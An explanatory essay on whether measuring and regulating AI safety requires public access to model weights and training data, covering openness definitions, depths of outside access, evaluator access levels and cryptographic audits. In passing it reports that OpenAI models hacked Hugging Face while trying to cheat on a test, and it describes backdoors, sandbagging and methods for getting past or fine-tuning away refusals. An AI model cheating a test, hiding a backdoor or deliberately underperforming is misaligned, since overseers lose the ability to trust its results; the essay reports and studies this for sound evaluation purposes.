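# The argument that measuring and regulating AI safety requires open access to models and training data

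## What "open" and "access" mean for an AI model

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, images, code or other material on request. Its behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers it learns in training, which run to billions in a large model. Anyone who has the weights can run, inspect and alter the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and a few publish nearly everything that went into the model, including the text it learned from. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which practice is safest, and much of the disagreement is over whether outsiders can judge a model that its developer keeps private.

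Measuring a model's safety means finding out what it can do, how it fails, and how much effort it takes to defeat its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping people cause harm). Regulating its safety adds rules for the developer, officials who check compliance, and penalties for violations.

### How developers make a model

Most leading developers describe only in outline how they make their models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for one family of language models.

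Ai2's team began by cleaning a pool of about 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), much of it from the web and academic papers, and then put together a training mix of about 6 trillion. Developers repeat some documents in a mix and leave others out, so anyone who wants to know what a model learned from needs the mix as well as the pool.

In pretraining, the main training run, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. The Olmo 3 models trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more chosen to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge, and finally on a batch with many long documents. For the larger of the two models, which has 32 billion weights, this took about 47 days on up to 1,024 high-end processors.

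Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not behave like a chatbot. In its announcement of the base model *Prelude 9B*, the EU-funded consortium OpenEuroLLM warns that the model has no refusal behaviour, cannot hold a conversation, and should not be deployed as a chatbot without further training and safety measures.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the behaviour of an existing model. Olmo 3's reasoning version first learned to imitate worked examples, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practised on problems, receiving a numerical reward for good answers. Software could mark many of these problems. The three stages took about nine days. The whole training run for the 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days and cost $2.75 million at a rental price of $2 per processor-hour, excluding the research needed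 to develop the training method.

As a safeguard, developers can fine-tune a model to refuse certain requests, which changes its weights. Once the model is in service, they can also run separate programs on their own servers to screen requests and answers. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals, which more fine-tuning can remove, but usually runs the model without the screening programs.

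Each stage leaves something behind that a developer could share:

| Stage | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Data collection | The pool of source material, the final mix, the code that filtered it |
| Main training | The base model's weights, intermediate versions saved along the way, training code, logs |
| Fine-tuning | Example answers, preference pairs, practice problems, a saved version after each step, the final weights |
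| Safeguards | Filters, the policies behind them, results of internal safety tests |
| Deployment | Usage logs, user feedback, records of misuse |

Unusually, Ai2 published nearly everything in the first three rows, along with the code for its tests. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) observed in *The Model Openness Framework* that developers usually release neither their main training data nor the feedback they collect from chatbot users.

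A model can also change after release. According to an update to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, the institute gave the larger reasoning model another 21 days of reinforcement learning (the practice-and-reward step) after the launch, and the model's score on one test of following instructions rose by more than 20 points. So a safety result for one version may not hold for the next.

### From closed to fully open

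Openness is a matter of degree, though people tend to talk as if a model is either open or closed. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that "open model" typically means that the model's weights are released, whether or not the developer releases anything else.

A closed model's weights stay with its developer. Other people use the model through an app or an API, which sends their inputs to the developer's servers and returns the outputs. Claude Fable 5.2, which the US company Anthropic released in November 2026, is a closed model. Anthropic can change it, withdraw it or limit what customers do with it.

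None of that is possible for an open-weight model once people have copied it. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI has released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open-weight model in the world by number of weights. The article calls the model "open-source" and then explains that in AI the term mainly means open weights. Companies and journalists do use the term this way, and it often causes confusion.

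With only a model's weights and the necessary hardware, anyone can run the model privately, study its internal computations and fine-tune it for a new purpose. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) explains that nobody can reliably reconstruct the training data from the weights, because training compresses the data and loses information. An outsider who finds a bias in an open-weight model can try to patch it, but without the training data can only guess which documents caused it and cannot retrain the model from the start.

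Some developers release only part of their training data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, gives the example of Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with a good amount of theirs. Fully open models, such as Olmo 3, are published with their weights, training data, training code and intermediate versions. Prelude 9B, a newer model, is nearly fully open. OpenEuroLLM has published its weights, code, logs and test results, but was still preparing the data from the last phase of training when it announced the model.

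Intermediate versions of a model help researchers find the stage of training at which a change occurred. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning alters the way models use what they represent internally, compared six base models with their finished versions. It could follow the change stage by stage for only three of them, two from the Olmo family and the Swiss model Apertus, because their developers had released a version after each stage. Ai2 has since released Olmicro, five small models with versions saved throughout training, so that researchers can also return to an earlier point and try a different training recipe from there. Training data has other uses. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) cites work that used Olmo's training data to study whether the date at which a model's knowledge supposedly ends matches the information it relies on.

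White and colleagues distinguish "completeness", which is what a developer publishes, from "openness", which is what the licence lets people do with it. They list 17 components that a developer could release, from datasets to documentation, and sort models into three classes by how many come under a suitable licence. The weights of Meta's Llama 3.2 are public, for example, but Nobel and colleagues point out that its licence excludes any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out.

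In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, made the best-known attempt to draw a line on this scale. Its definition of open-source AI requires a system to come with its weights and the complete code used to train and run it, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it. The developer may keep the training data private, but must give enough information about them that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This includes where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them, and where to get any that are public or for sale.

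The initiative defends this in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a page of answers to common questions. Its argument is that developers may not lawfully pass on much useful material, such as patient records, and that a rule demanding it would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. With a detailed description, a hospital could assemble a matching dataset from its own patients. The page is slightly stricter than the definition itself, since it requires developers to share any data they may legally reshare. A description may be enough to build a similar model, but it doesn't let anyone interested in safety search the training data for a particular passage.

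Few prominent models meet even this standard. When volunteers tested the definition, Olmo and four others passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed for missing components or unsuitable terms. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of the sixteen notable open releases it covers includes the data recipe the definition requires.

### How deep the access goes, and who has it

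A developer can let outsiders examine a model by publishing it, but can also keep the model closed and let a few people look at it closely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out four terms that researchers use to describe this second kind of arrangement.

**Black-box access** is the ability to send inputs to a model and see its outputs. It lets an outsider test the model with a set of questions, or try to get a harmful answer from it, instead of only reading the developer's own account.

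**Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. A tester can use these probabilities to run an automated search for wording that gets past a refusal. Refusals can look the same when the tester sees only the outputs, but the probabilities show which changes of wording make the model more likely to comply.

**White-box access** is the ability to examine and modify a model's weights and internal computations. It lets a tester fine-tune the model to find out whether it lacks a dangerous ability or has only been trained to refuse to use it. Some companies sell fine-tuning through an API but restrict the data customers may use.

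**Outside-the-box access** covers information about how a model was made and how people use it, including data, code, documents and internal test results. It lets an auditor check whether the questions in a safety test were already in the training data, which would inflate the score. This kind of access is independent of the other three. A person can have all of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights and know little about its data, or read a developer's files without sending the model a question.

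Some of the boundaries are conventional. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, put a model's written-out reasoning at the black-box level, since it is a kind of output. It fits better under grey-box, because a developer can show users the answer and hold the reasoning back. They also consider how long access lasts, which the four terms leave out. Outside evaluators may get more than 20 working days with a model or less than a week, and three days of deep access may be less useful than a month of shallow access.

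All of this concerns depth. Who gets the access is a separate question, and people constantly run the two together. Anthropic's newest model is a handy illustration. As Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, the two names refer to one underlying model. Fable carries strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone; organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Neither group can download the weights. Laying depth against breadth gives a grid:

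| Depth of access | Open to anyone | Open to vetted people only |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Claude Fable 5.2, through an app or API | Claude Mythos 5.2, for organisations that Anthropic approves |
| Grey-box | An API that returns output probabilities with each answer | An evaluator reads a closed model's full reasoning before release |
| White-box | Kimi K3.1 Pro, as a download | An auditor runs experiments on weights that stay on the developer's servers |
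| Outside-the-box | Olmo 3's training data, code and logs | A regulator reads internal test results in confidence |

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between releasing a component and people being able to use it. It puts the price of the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from 2024, at $200,000 to $300,000, not including servers. Renting costs less at first, but considerably fewer people can examine a very large model than can download it.

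Restricted or structured access covers people in quite different positions. An academic applies for access and may be refused. An auditor typically works under an agreement with the company whose model they are examining. A regulator may have a legal right to demand what it needs, and can act on what it finds.

Showing that black-box testing misses serious dangers supports deeper access, which is lower in the grid, but doesn't by itself support public access (the left column) over restricted access (the right column). Advocates of public access want developers to give everyone access at every level, down to the training data. Advocates of restricted access think restricted access to the same depth is enough. Those who oppose publishing the most capable models object mainly to giving anyone white-box access, because a developer cannot withdraw it later.

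## The case for public access: safety cannot be measured or regulated in private

The demand that anyone should be able to examine a model is older than ChatGPT. In 2020 the US company OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, then an exceptionally large language model, but did not release the weights. That July a group of volunteers, mostly software engineers and hobbyists, opened a chat server called EleutherAI and began building a copy that anyone could download. Phang, Bradley and colleagues recall in *EleutherAI* (2022) that they wanted to ensure that the dangers of such models "would not be hidden behind closed doors". By early 2022 they had published a model with 20 billion weights, along with the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training models. EleutherAI is now a non-profit research institute, and much of the case for public access originated with its members.

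### Why EleutherAI copied GPT-3

In its 2021 essay *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, EleutherAI argued that a large model should be released because some safety research needs the model itself. Nobody can do much interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) without the weights, and small models are a poor substitute because some abilities appear only in large ones. EleutherAI also took seriously the possibility that the first AI able to transform the world would be a scaled-up version of existing models. GPT-3 had been around for a while without causing a catastrophe, so models of its size seemed safe enough to study, and researchers could learn from them before more dangerous ones arrived.

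Publishing a model can also help people who want to do harm. EleutherAI argued that more than 99% of the damage was done when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed that a simple method works if you spend enough money on it. The essay lists six similar models from other organisations and argues that if volunteers with donated computing power could build one, "just about anyone can". EleutherAI also guessed that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would cause more than 99% of the harm, and those are presumably the ones who can pay to train their own models. None of these percentages comes from data. EleutherAI concluded that trying to keep the technology from these actors was "futile", and that it was better to equip everyone else to study it and use it well.

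EleutherAI was scornful of keeping models private. Its essay argues that a large company loses little by putting its model behind a paid API and calling this a contribution to safety, and compares the practice to security theatre. It also argues that troll farms were already cheap and that keeping language models scarce would not stop them.

But EleutherAI would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with a quadrillion weights, several thousand times the size of GPT-3, because nobody could know what it might be capable of. So the essay defends publishing a copy of something that already exists. That defence does not apply to a developer whose model is well ahead of everyone else's, and by EleutherAI's reasoning that developer perhaps ought not to release it.

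*OLMo* (2024), Ai2's paper on an early version of its fully open model, makes a similar comparison. It admits that people may use the model to cause harm, but argues that a stricter licence would not remove the overall risk because comparable models were already available under very permissive ones. EleutherAI's members have never been absolutists about openness. Phang and colleagues included a passage headed "Not Everything Should Be Public", about research that could do more harm than good, and EleutherAI now works on safeguards that survive fine-tuning in open-weight models.

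### Why the data matter as well

In 2023 Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, submitted the statement *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem* to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings between senators and outside experts. The statement emphasizes training data much more than the 2021 essay did.

Because EleutherAI publishes its training data, a writer can check whether a model learned from their work. A researcher can check whether the model is inventing something or drawing on its training data, and can look for social biases in that data. Biderman argues that none of this is possible with a closed model. She adds two questions that policymakers care about and that require the data to answer: what makes a model more likely to reproduce long passages, and whether it can derive scientific facts that are not in its training data. The second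 matters for safety because filtering a known recipe for a toxin out of the data achieves little if the model can work the recipe out for itself.

Biderman also complains that the same model gets different scores on the same benchmark in different papers. She wants the test code, training data and experimental setup opened to scrutiny, but the discrepancies seem to justify less openness than that. Publishing only the test code and settings would clear up many of them, even for a closed model. Researchers need the training data for a different purpose, which is to check whether it contains test questions (benchmark contamination).

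Others made the point about benchmarks in 2024, when the US government asked for comments on open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises some of the 362 responses. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, argued that auditors, regulators and others can fully understand what a safety benchmark measures only if they have the weights, the data and the code. Without all three, it said, they cannot tell how far the developer trained the model to do well on the benchmark. EleutherAI argued that people who plan to use a model in a particular setting should be able to look through its training data for signs that it is unsafe there.

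In July 2026 Ai2 made the same case more broadly, arguing that researchers need the data, code, intermediate versions and test results, not only outputs, to assess a developer's claims about safety. Ai2 cites three groups of outside researchers who used its Olmo models. One studied demographic bias in clinical uses, another studied how models reason about drug names, and a third showed that paraphrased benchmark questions in the training data can make models appear to have improved more than they have. These are good examples of what open data make possible, but all three studies used Olmo, and their findings may not apply to leading closed models.

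### Why not just let some outsiders in?

A company could meet most of these demands by showing its model and data to selected people. Biderman objects to making company-approved auditors the only outsiders who can examine a widely used system. She told the senators that companies "regularly suspend accounts for researchers trying to test the limitations of their models", but her statement gives no cases. The only relevant link in the passage leads to a Reuters story about Google's oversight of its own research.

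She has a better example of how easily outside researchers can lose access to a private model. Google worked with several academics on Baldur, a model for formal mathematical reasoning built on a private model, Minerva. When the project ended, the academics lost access to the model they had helped create. Baldur was not a safety project, but a safety researcher who found something odd in a private model could likewise be unable to re-examine it a year later.

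In a section of her statement headed "Closed Models are not Safe: Their Dangers are Just Hidden", Biderman argues that the filters on commercial products do more to make models look safe than to make them safe. She links to a New Scientist story about OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which added words such as "black" or "female" to some users' prompts. This made the pictures more diverse but did not remove any bias in the model. She is just as critical of tools meant to detect AI-written text. She writes that experts knew these tools were unreliable but had trouble making the case because they could not evaluate the private ones.

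Much of this supports independent testing in general. An outsider with an ordinary account can often show that a filter is easy to bypass, but cannot easily show that the filter hides a deeper fault, or that a model with no visible problems has no hidden ones.

### The argument about power

The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards for the most powerful models and perhaps a licence to develop them. In response, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that these measures would make things worse.

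He argues that nobody can guarantee that people will use a general-purpose model only for good, just as nobody can for a computer or a pen. A developer can offer that guarantee only by keeping the model and selling a narrow service based on it. But whoever holds the full model can fine-tune it, study its weights and use it to build the next one, so they pull further ahead of everyone who has only the service. They also know much more about it than anyone else, "including governments seeking to regulate or constrain them". Criminals can still steal the weights, which are just numbers, and rich companies and states can train their own. He concludes that the rule would withhold the technology mainly from the people who might have used it to protect themselves.

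Howard would rather have the world's experts in cybersecurity and biological weapons work with the best models and publish what they find than leave that work to a handful of people in one company. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have justified their own existence in much the same way, arguing that nobody can properly understand the risks of AI without access to the best models. If the companies need the best models to study safety, it is hard to see how anyone else could study it without them.

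Howard's position still fits poorly with the case for better measurement, because he thinks nobody can ensure that a general-purpose model is safe. He would regulate how people use models rather than how they develop them, and would require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. Biderman and Ai2, by contrast, want to test the model itself. Howard also assumed there was plenty of time to learn, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%, which looks far too low from 2026.

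The argument gained wider support a few months later, when Mozilla published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in the week of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The statement has 1,821 signatures, including those of Biderman, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan. The signatories accept that people can abuse open models, but say the same of proprietary ones, and argue that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". They want openness to support independent research and help regulators monitor large AI systems. They acknowledge that they disagree about how developers should release open models, and the statement does not commit them to publishing everything.

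Two of the signatories wrote the following week, in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), that open-source AI could let governments and public interest groups look for bias and security flaws. As evidence, they said that open source had already helped people catch critical bugs in AI development tools. Those tools are ordinary software, and a programmer can find a mistake by reading the code. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, so the example only shows that openness works for code, which few people dispute.

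AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes the most explicit link between openness and regulation. It argues that developers, auditors and regulators who have access to the underlying model can look for "concealed failure modes", such as a tendency to insert backdoors into the code it writes. Without open models at the frontier, the article argues, everyone has to rent from a few firms that they cannot inspect, which it calls "digital feudalism". It also makes concessions that some other advocates of openness would not. It grants that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one, and it would accept a rule requiring developers to get outside evaluations before release and share the findings with government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

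### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026 the cause gained much wealthier supporters. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models, and the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter defending open weights. The letter had 25 signatories at first (Fortune, 2026). By 3 August it had more than 270, including Mozilla and EleutherAI, according to Microsoft's page hosting the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

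Most of the letter is about competition, cost and American leadership, but two paragraphs deal with safety. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models are not safe by default, since they can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". (That month OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on an internal test.) If society depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure, whereas open weights let many more people look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards.

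The letter's arguments are similar to those of EleutherAI and Howard, but its signatories ask for much less than EleutherAI and Howard would like. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent any American ban or limit on open-weight models, and its requests support his reading. The signatories want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They do not ask any company to publish its weights or training data, and they are defending models like Kimi, whose training data stay private.

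Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Google still depend on closed models and that nothing in the letter would oblige them to change, which explains how they could sign it. Of the frontier labs, only Anthropic declined to sign.

The signatories also stand to gain. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, notes that open-weight models could spread the use of AI and so increase chip sales for firms like Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that some of Nvidia's biggest customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, want to rely on it less, which makes a large market of people running their own models more attractive to Nvidia. Replit, a software company that builds on other firms' models, would like cheaper ones. OpenAI may not want the government deciding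 which models a company can offer. Forlini acknowledges that some of the concern is probably genuine.

Commercial interest is not new in this debate. The signatories of Mozilla's statement included people from Meta, the French AI company Mistral and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Howard complained that the white paper he attacked had many authors with ties to OpenAI and Google. An argument can be sound even if a company profits from it, but the company's support for openness can fade when its interests change. Meta had long championed open models, but by August 2025, AI Frontiers noted, it had delayed its largest one and suggested that it might keep future models behind paywalls, citing "novel safety concerns", though it signed the letter a year later.

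### The argument in six premises

No single one of these documents contains the whole argument, and most of the people behind them would quarrel with some part of it. Put together from their separate statements, it runs like this:

1. Rules on AI safety need measurements that do not rest on the developer's word.
2. Measuring a model's safety requires its weights.
3. It also requires the training data.
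4. The access that developers grant is too narrow, and outsiders depend too much on the developer to keep it.
5. Closed development concentrates expertise in a few firms.
6. When only a few firms have the expertise, society is less able to respond to people who misuse AI.

Therefore developers should publish their models' weights and training data.

Even if premises 1 to 3 hold without exception, they establish how much access is needed, not who should have it. A government inspector could examine the weights and data at the developer's offices and keep them confidential, much as a bank examiner reads loan files that the public never sees. The AI Frontiers argument that auditors and regulators need the underlying model supports giving it to them. Advocates of openness often conclude that a model should be published because outsiders cannot check it, but the first three premises are not enough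 to justify that conclusion.

Premise 4 partly supports the case for public access. But a developer could widen access that is too narrow, and a law could give a regulator the right to see everything and stop developers from withdrawing access or closing researchers' accounts. It is harder for a law to make the results checkable. If an inspector reports that a model passed and nobody else can repeat the test, the public has to trust the inspector instead of the developer. Ai2's insistence that other researchers be able to reproduce a finding is therefore an argument for wide access in particular, and probably the best one in premise 4.

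Premise 5 is about how many people understand the models. Even with perfect access, a team of twenty inspectors is small, and its members must be recruited from people with the necessary expertise. Howard's point about governments applies here, because a regulator with a legal right to every file must still understand the files. If everyone who understands them works for the developers, the regulator will end up asking the developers what they mean. Concentrated expertise therefore worsens the dependence described in premise 4, even where the law grants broad access. Premise 5 doesn't establish which models people need in order to learn. EleutherAI's original plan was to train researchers on a copy of an existing model, and someone who opposes publishing the most capable models could support that plan, including with public funding.

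So the case for public access to the newest and most capable models depends mostly on premise 6. If attackers have these models, defenders need them too, and last year's model may not be enough. But publication also gives the model to attackers, so the argument must also assume that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. EleutherAI's answer in 2021 was that attackers would get the technology anyway. That was plausible for a copy of GPT-3, but it is much less plausible for a model more advanced than all others, which EleutherAI said it would not publish.

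Howard and the signatories of the July letter fill the gap mostly by analogy with open-source software, where public scrutiny has a good record. The analogy is weaker for model weights. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, its maintainers can fix it, and once everyone has updated, an attacker gains nothing by keeping the old version. An attacker who wants a model without safeguards can keep the old weights indefinitely, and they will work as well as they did at release. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, singled out this part of the letter in the company's reply, writing that broad access seems at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

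## The case for restricted access: give auditors and regulators depth without publishing

Someone who shares Amodei's doubts about broad access can still accept that outsiders need to see inside a model. Supporters of restricted access want developers to open their weights, data and internal test results only to auditors, regulators and some researchers.

### From structured access to research access

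The usual name for this arrangement, structured access, comes from Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) starts from the fact that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. He argues that sharing part of the file is a poor way to control the tool, because people end up knowing either too little to use it or enough to use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose answers were often offensive. Its makers published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text, and determined users could find a substitute online.

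Shevlane proposes keeping the model on the developer's servers and letting people use it remotely. The developer can then set rules about who uses the model and for what, watch for violations, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

So far this describes an ordinary paid API, which EleutherAI had compared to security theatre. But Shevlane also wanted to let outsiders study a model's internals without having a copy of it. A researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model, and the developer would run it and return the results. Approved researchers could get deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model.

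In 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager investigated what access researchers need. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) lists the main styles of access that Bucknall and Trager identified: sampling a model's outputs, inspecting it, fine-tuning it and modifying it. A developer has to decide which of these to offer, for which parts of the model, and to whom. Kembery and colleagues warn that nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, but that tight restrictions could delay safety research in the years before models become more dangerous, when it may be most useful.

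### Three levels of access for evaluators

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, for testing a model for dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one below. They intend the levels to match three standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but does not explain what that means in practice.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
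|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator sees | Outputs, written-out reasoning, versions saved during training | The probabilities behind each output, the safety filters' responses | The model's internal computations in full |
| What the evaluator changes | Turns filters on or off; uses a version without refusal training | Fine-tunes on any data; alters how the model picks its next word | Alters internal states; fine-tunes towards a goal of the evaluator's choosing |
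| What the developer tells them | Sensitive topics in the training data and topics left out; the model's standing instructions; how the safeguards work and perform; brief assurances about internal tests | How it ran its internal tests; the settings for tools and outputs | What is in the datasets and how it chose them; full internal test reports; filter thresholds; rules for its own staff |
| Time allowed | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
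| When it might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

AL1 gives an evaluator more access than a customer gets. With a version that has had no refusal training, an evaluator can start to tell whether a model is unable to help with a cyberattack or merely declines to. But the evaluator still has to try inputs one at a time, so the result depends heavily on how good they are at thinking of them. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

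The probabilities available at AL2 make finding rare failures less a matter of luck. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while the probabilities can reveal it much sooner. Fine-tuning the model to stop refusing gives a better idea of the worst it could do. At AL3 the evaluator can also look inside the model for signs that it is lying or deliberately doing badly on a test. Charnock and colleagues base their hopes for AL3 on work with open models, since no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed one.

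Even AL3 gives the evaluator a detailed breakdown of the training data and, in the fullest version, lets them run controlled searches, but it does not give them a copy. That access would let an auditor check for known test questions, but would be less useful to someone who wanted to retrain the model without certain documents and see what changed.

The scheme is weakest in its treatment of time. Charnock and colleagues say that AL1 leaves too little time to design new tests and that AL2 leaves enough, yet they set the same minimum of 20 working days for both, which is the figure in the EU code.

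They don't estimate the cost of any level, but they do describe the risks. At AL1 the main security risk is that a malicious evaluator does harm with the version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. At AL2 the probabilities can reveal details of the model's architecture, and an evaluator's successful methods for defeating the safeguards would be valuable to criminals if they leaked. At AL3 someone might reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even its weights. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

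The developer's staff have to build the controls and supervise the visitors, and not every company has people who know how. A long evaluation can delay a release. If the developer keeps working on the model in the meantime, the evaluators may end up testing a quite different model from the one customers get. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with measures that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and a staff member who coordinates the evaluation. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies.

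Charnock and colleagues warn against treating documents and model access as substitutes for each other. A company that shares many documents may be tempted to limit access to its model, but even an evaluator with the entire training dataset can find it very hard to detect a backdoor from outputs alone.

### Looking inside without taking the weights away

Much of AL2 and AL3 could be done through a **research API**. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the evaluator sends instructions, such as to fine-tune the model on certain data or return its internal activity for a certain input. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from the US company Thinking Machines, describes a similar service the company already sells, called Tinker. Customers can fine-tune hosted models with their own data and training methods, while the company monitors what they do and can cut them off.

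A research API lets evaluators run many experiments on a model, but they see only what the developer has built the API to return, and they have to trust that it serves the same model customers use. Returning more information also makes the model easier to copy.

**Supervised on-site work** suits material that a developer will not send anywhere, such as transcripts of internal tests. Evaluators read it in a company room after a background check, sometimes with an escort, while the system logs which files they open. This arrangement probably gives them the best chance of checking a suspicion, since they can ask for another file or question the engineer who wrote it. But the developer chooses what they can see, and they may leave without any evidence they can show others to support their conclusions.

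**Secure computing environments** protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a processor that can run a program on data without letting the machine's owner read either. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the tests, and each gets only the results they agreed on beforehand. The developer doesn't see the test questions, so it cannot train on them. The evaluator still has to decide in advance what to run, and both sides have to trust the hardware. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone has to be online at the same time, and they think such tools need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large models.

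**Cryptographic proofs** require less trust than any of these. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the standard definition, which uses a public statement *x*, for example that a model gets at least 90% on a particular test, and a private witness *w*, here the model itself. A relation *R* contains every pair (*x*, *w*) in which the witness makes the statement true. The proof shows that the developer holds some *w* for which (*x*, *w*) is in *R*, and reveals nothing more about *w*.

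Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZkAudit on this principle. It works in three steps:

1. The developer publishes digital fingerprints of the training data and the finished weights. These reveal nothing about the contents, but the developer cannot change the contents later without someone noticing.
2. The developer publishes a proof that training on those data, step by step, produced those weights.
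3. An auditor sends a question in the form of a function, *F*(data, weights). The developer computes the answer in private and publishes it with a proof that the computation was honest.

Anyone can check a proof in about ten milliseconds. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried the system on image classifiers and a film recommender, and the image models lost at most 0.7 percentage points of accuracy compared with ordinary training. Checking whether any of 1,020 flower photographs resembled a copyright holder's picture cost $108. An audit that trained the recommender twice to see how a change in its inputs would alter its recommendations cost $8,456. The researchers compare this with the $13 million that a large listed company pays on average for a financial audit, but the comparison is rather favourable to their system because the recommender covered only 3,706 films.

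The proofs are slow to produce. For one of the image models, proving a single training step on a single picture took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The main training run for Olmo 3 covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. In June 2026, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* still described proofs of training as prototypes that researchers were trying to take beyond toy examples.

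ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, and it offers no protection if someone tampered with the data before training. An auditor also has to know what to ask, a more basic limit that faster computers would not remove. A proof can establish that no picture in a dataset resembles a given picture, or that a model passes a given test, but not that the test was a good one. Nobody can write a function that determines whether a model is safe. A researcher browsing through a model's internals might find a problem that no one had thought to ask about.

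*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends secure hardware for people willing to trust it, and zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits whose results others may want to recheck. For now, then, cryptographic proofs can settle narrow questions about small models, but a deep evaluation of a leading model has to rely on people both sides trust. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues developed ZkAudit partly because they think such trusted third parties are "rarely practical", since an auditor needs rare expertise, strong security and the confidence of a company guarding its secrets.

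### Staged release: restricted access as a step towards openness

Restricted access can be temporary. In July 2026, after publishing the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines set out a policy of using restrictions to find out whether a model is safe to publish. The company wants strong open models because it fears that expertise will otherwise be concentrated in a few labs, but it accepts that publication is irreversible and that indiscriminate release would be unsafe. Its rule is to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step.

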